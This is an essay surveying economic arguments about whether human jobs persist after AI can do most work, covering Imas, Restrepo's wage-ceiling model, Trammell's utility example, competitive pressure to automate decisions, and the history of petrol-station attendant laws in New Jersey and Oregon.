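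The estimate is stronger evidence that spending will shift than that it will shift towards work done by people. The services that grew in the past include insurance and air travel, and few passengers care whether a human issued their ticket. Many of these industries employed people because no machine could do the work, which would no longer be true in a world with HLMI.

Imas therefore also looks at what rich people buy now. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He suggests that part of the attraction is having what others can't. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. This desire is hard to satisfy because it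 depends on comparison with other people. But a beach house is exclusive too, so the desire leads to human work only if buyers find human work more exclusive than a machine's, as they did with the art prints.

Some businesses have already found that customers want staff. According to Imas, Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. The economist Adam Ozimek makes a similar point in Economic Innovation Group's podcast *AI and the Human Touch* (2026). Some jobs that rely on the human touch still exist although employers could, in theory, have automated them long ago. This is good evidence that a capable machine does not always end a job, but weaker evidence for Imas's prediction that such jobs will multiply.

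*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, draws the opposite lesson from history. World output has grown by three or four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, much of it from automating tasks, and people's preference for human work did not prevent this. Weavers, for example, lost most of their work to machines, even if their customers liked them.

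Imas replies that machine-made cloth replaced handmade cloth because most households were too poor to pay for anything else. He expects people to pay for the human element again once the basics are cheap enough. This may happen with some goods, but plenty of people today could afford a handmade shirt and buy a factory-made one anyway. They may be more willing to pay extra for a human teacher, since they spend time with the teacher but never meet the shirt's maker.

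Imas argues that in rich countries spending and jobs will move towards human services, and that these services will remain a substantial part of the economy. He does not argue that workers' share of total income will rise, or even stay where it is. He is more worried about poorer countries, many of which make standardised goods for export.

The household in the example also kept its $60,000 income, a large assumption if its members lose their jobs. If most income goes to people who own machines, the demand for human services depends on how many carers, cooks and musicians those owners want to hire, or on how much governments redistribute.

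### Jobs with a shrinking share of income

A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo separates the survival of human work from its share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that either people or computers can do each kind of work *ω*. The amount done is

*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*) / *α*(*ω*),

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is computing power, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. The model assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total computing power grows without limit.

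Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming enormously expensive. He suggests it may include hospitality, arts and crafts, and judicial work.

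In this model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. AGI, as Restrepo defines it, makes it possible to automate everything, but not always worthwhile. It is therefore less demanding than HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

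Nobody in the model pays a worker more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. Total wages therefore have a ceiling, while output keeps growing. If *H* is the computing power that would replace all human work, and *Q* is now the economy's total computing power, labor's share of income can be no more than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

With *H* fixed at 100, the limit is 50 percent when *Q* is 100, 10 percent when *Q* is 900, and 1 percent when *Q* is 9,900. Workers may earn the same amount in all three cases, even though the rest of the economy has grown.

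Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the top of that range would perform 8 × 10²⁷, so labor's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶. The exact share is very speculative, but it would be close to zero even if the estimate for computers were a trillion times too high.

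Workers could receive a tiny share of income without being poor. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or other scarce resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less confident that workers would benefit. They point out that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

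Restrepo and Imas can both be right about employment. An economy could employ half its adults as carers, teachers and musicians while paying them 2 percent of its income. Whoever owned the computers would have most of the money, and probably much of the political influence that comes with it.

They differ more on what people will pay for a human. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can outweigh the human touch. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if a machine offered the skill of the world's best therapists at any hour, and whether parents would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but not for a Catholic Mass, which requires a priest, because no amount of computing power would make a machine one.

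Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem with athletes, whose struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay to see. For athletes, *α* would be infinite, and the ceiling on wages would disappear. But growth could continue, because the economy can expand without more sport. As long as the value of an athlete's work is limited, spending on sport is too, so its share of output shrinks as the economy grows.

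They see another important gap in Restrepo's model, which leaves out how people change what they buy as they get richer. That change is the basis of Imas's argument. Danial Lashkari, one of the response's authors, also co-wrote the study behind the 75 percent estimate.

Human work would keep its economic importance in a model like Restrepo's only if some bottleneck stayed unautomated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical work and finds that human labor persists, even with unlimited computing power, if at least one essential physical task can never be automated. Sprinting and celebrating Mass are not essential in this sense. A law could create such a bottleneck, for example by requiring a human judge to approve every commercial contract. Trade could then grow only as fast as judges could review contracts, so judges' time would become extraordinarily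 valuable, as would changing the law.

Economic models often omit such rules. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, does not include regulations that could restrict the automation of lawyers and judges, though future versions may.

### Whether richer people would keep buying human work

In a simple example, the economist Philip Trammell shows that labor's share of income could rise towards 100 percent even if people care only slightly about human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) measures a person's satisfaction as

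*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human work the person consumes. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and humans at most one. If prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each, labor's share of spending is

*L*e^(−*L*) / (*L*e^(−*L*) + 10*K*e^(−*K*)).

The table keeps *L* at 1 and lets *K* grow.

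| Machine-made goods per person | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

When people have ten units of machine-made goods, they still get most of their satisfaction from those goods. But they have so much that one more unit is nearly worthless to them, so they spend almost all their money on the work of musicians and athletes, which is still scarce.

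Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, partly because other things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will stay scarce too. Armies and lawyers may also absorb unlimited spending, because each side wants more than its rival has. And some people might never get enough of some things machines could provide, such as extra years of life. Human work would have to compete with all of these for spending, and the parts of it that people buy for pleasure are a small share of the economy today. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of US GDP, about half of what mining contributes.

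His argument about time is more troubling for human performers. Someone who spends the evening at a concert can't spend it on anything else. If machines could provide a much better evening, people might stay at home even if the concert were free, just as most would turn down a free ticket to a film they expected to dislike. The argument applies less to care. A lonely widower may want to spend the evening with another person, and better films won't give him that. A patient also gives up no extra time by talking to a nurse who is changing a dressing.

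In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds a historical objection. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. Inventors kept giving people new things to buy. What billionaires buy now may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone will buy once everyone is that rich.

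Health care is a partial counterexample, since it has grown to 18 percent of US GDP. But people buy health care mainly to be healthy, and much of the money goes to drugs, equipment and work that no machine could do, so its growth doesn't show how much patients would pay for a human nurse if a machine were just as good.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people might reserve for humans even if machines could do it. The term suggests a less hopeful future for these jobs than Imas's argument does. If people want human teachers because they remember having them, demand may fade with a generation that grew up with machines, whereas demand based on the scarcity of human attention could grow as people get richer. Studies of chatbot users have found that preferences can shift within weeks, but nobody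 has yet followed children taught by machines.

### Competition and the human bottleneck

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that firms wanting to leave some decisions to humans may have to give this up to survive, because their competitors adopt AI to cut costs and gain customers. They expect the same pressure across the whole economy, because human decisions would be so slow compared with everything else. In their view, removing that delay would be such a large opportunity that someone would eventually take it.

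Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, adds that the largest gains come from automating a process completely. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, including ten days in which the chief executive and other managers make decisions. If machines do everything else a hundred times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9, and development takes 10.9 days. A rival that also automates the decisions needs one day, so it can bring out about eleven products in the time the first company takes to bring out one.

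The chief executive's job may therefore be less secure than people often assume. Shareholders might prefer a human in charge, but they would probably change their minds if the company kept losing customers. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person, but a board could comply and still approve whatever an AI recommended.

The argument is strongest where customers care only about the result and are free to buy from someone else. It doesn't apply to the world chess champion, who would keep the title even if a rival tournament replaced its players with engines. It also doesn't apply to Catholic priests, because a church could not win over Catholics by offering a faster Mass without a priest. Chess champions and priests can still lose their audience to other activities, but those activities don't replace them in their roles.

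Care is in between. An agency that offers robot nannies can attract parents who don't mind them, and may make human nannies relatively more expensive, but its robots can't satisfy parents who want a human. Robot nannies can take over the whole market only if hardly anyone is willing to pay extra for a human.

Courts and legislatures don't face ordinary competition. A burglary suspect can't choose a quicker court in another country, although companies can take a contract dispute to arbitration. But countries do compete with each other, and Growiec and Prettner suggest that the pressure to let AI decide may be strongest in the military. A government could respond by handing many decisions to machines while leaving every elected official in office. The number of legislators would then be a poor measure of how much governing people still did.

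### What happened to petrol-station attendants

A law that binds every competitor can preserve a job for a long time. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951. New Jersey's official reason was safety, but competition also played a part. According to a well-known account, Irving Reingold, a station owner in Hackensack, let drivers serve themselves and charged less than nearby stations, whose owners then persuaded legislators to ban self-service. Oregon's legislature gave a long list of reasons, including fire danger and youth unemployment.

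Most of these reasons were about performance. The main one was the risk of fire, but self-service spread through the rest of the country without drivers regularly causing fires. The bans remained anyway, and no station in New Jersey could gain an advantage by dismissing its attendants, because the law stopped all of them from doing so. Growiec's argument applies only if at least one competitor is allowed to remove the human.

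The bans also lasted because they cost each driver very little. If an attendant adds five cents to the price of a gallon, filling a 12-gallon tank costs 60 cents more, which is hardly enough to prompt a campaign for repeal. Many drivers also like the service. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, 73 percent of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol, though some may have preferred it because the law had given them little experience of anything else. A bill to allow self-service failed in New Jersey that year.

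Oregon removed its ban gradually. Legislators first allowed self-service in rural areas, where stations struggled to find staff at night, and officials suspended the ban during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 a new law let stations across the state offer self-service at up to half of their pumps. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff the other half and charge the same price at both.

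This history suggests that a law reserving work for humans can outlive its original purpose by decades if it costs little and applies to everyone. Laws barring machine doctors would be harder to maintain once the machines were clearly better than human doctors, because patients' health would suffer. Patients could also consult a machine in another state or country, whereas a driver in the middle of New Jersey has to buy petrol nearby.

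Oregon's compromise could also be a model for other jobs. A legislature could let hospitals use machine nurses but require them to provide a human nurse at no extra charge to any patient who asked. The number of human nurses would then depend on how many patients asked, and if few did, most nursing jobs would disappear even though the law still protected the choice.
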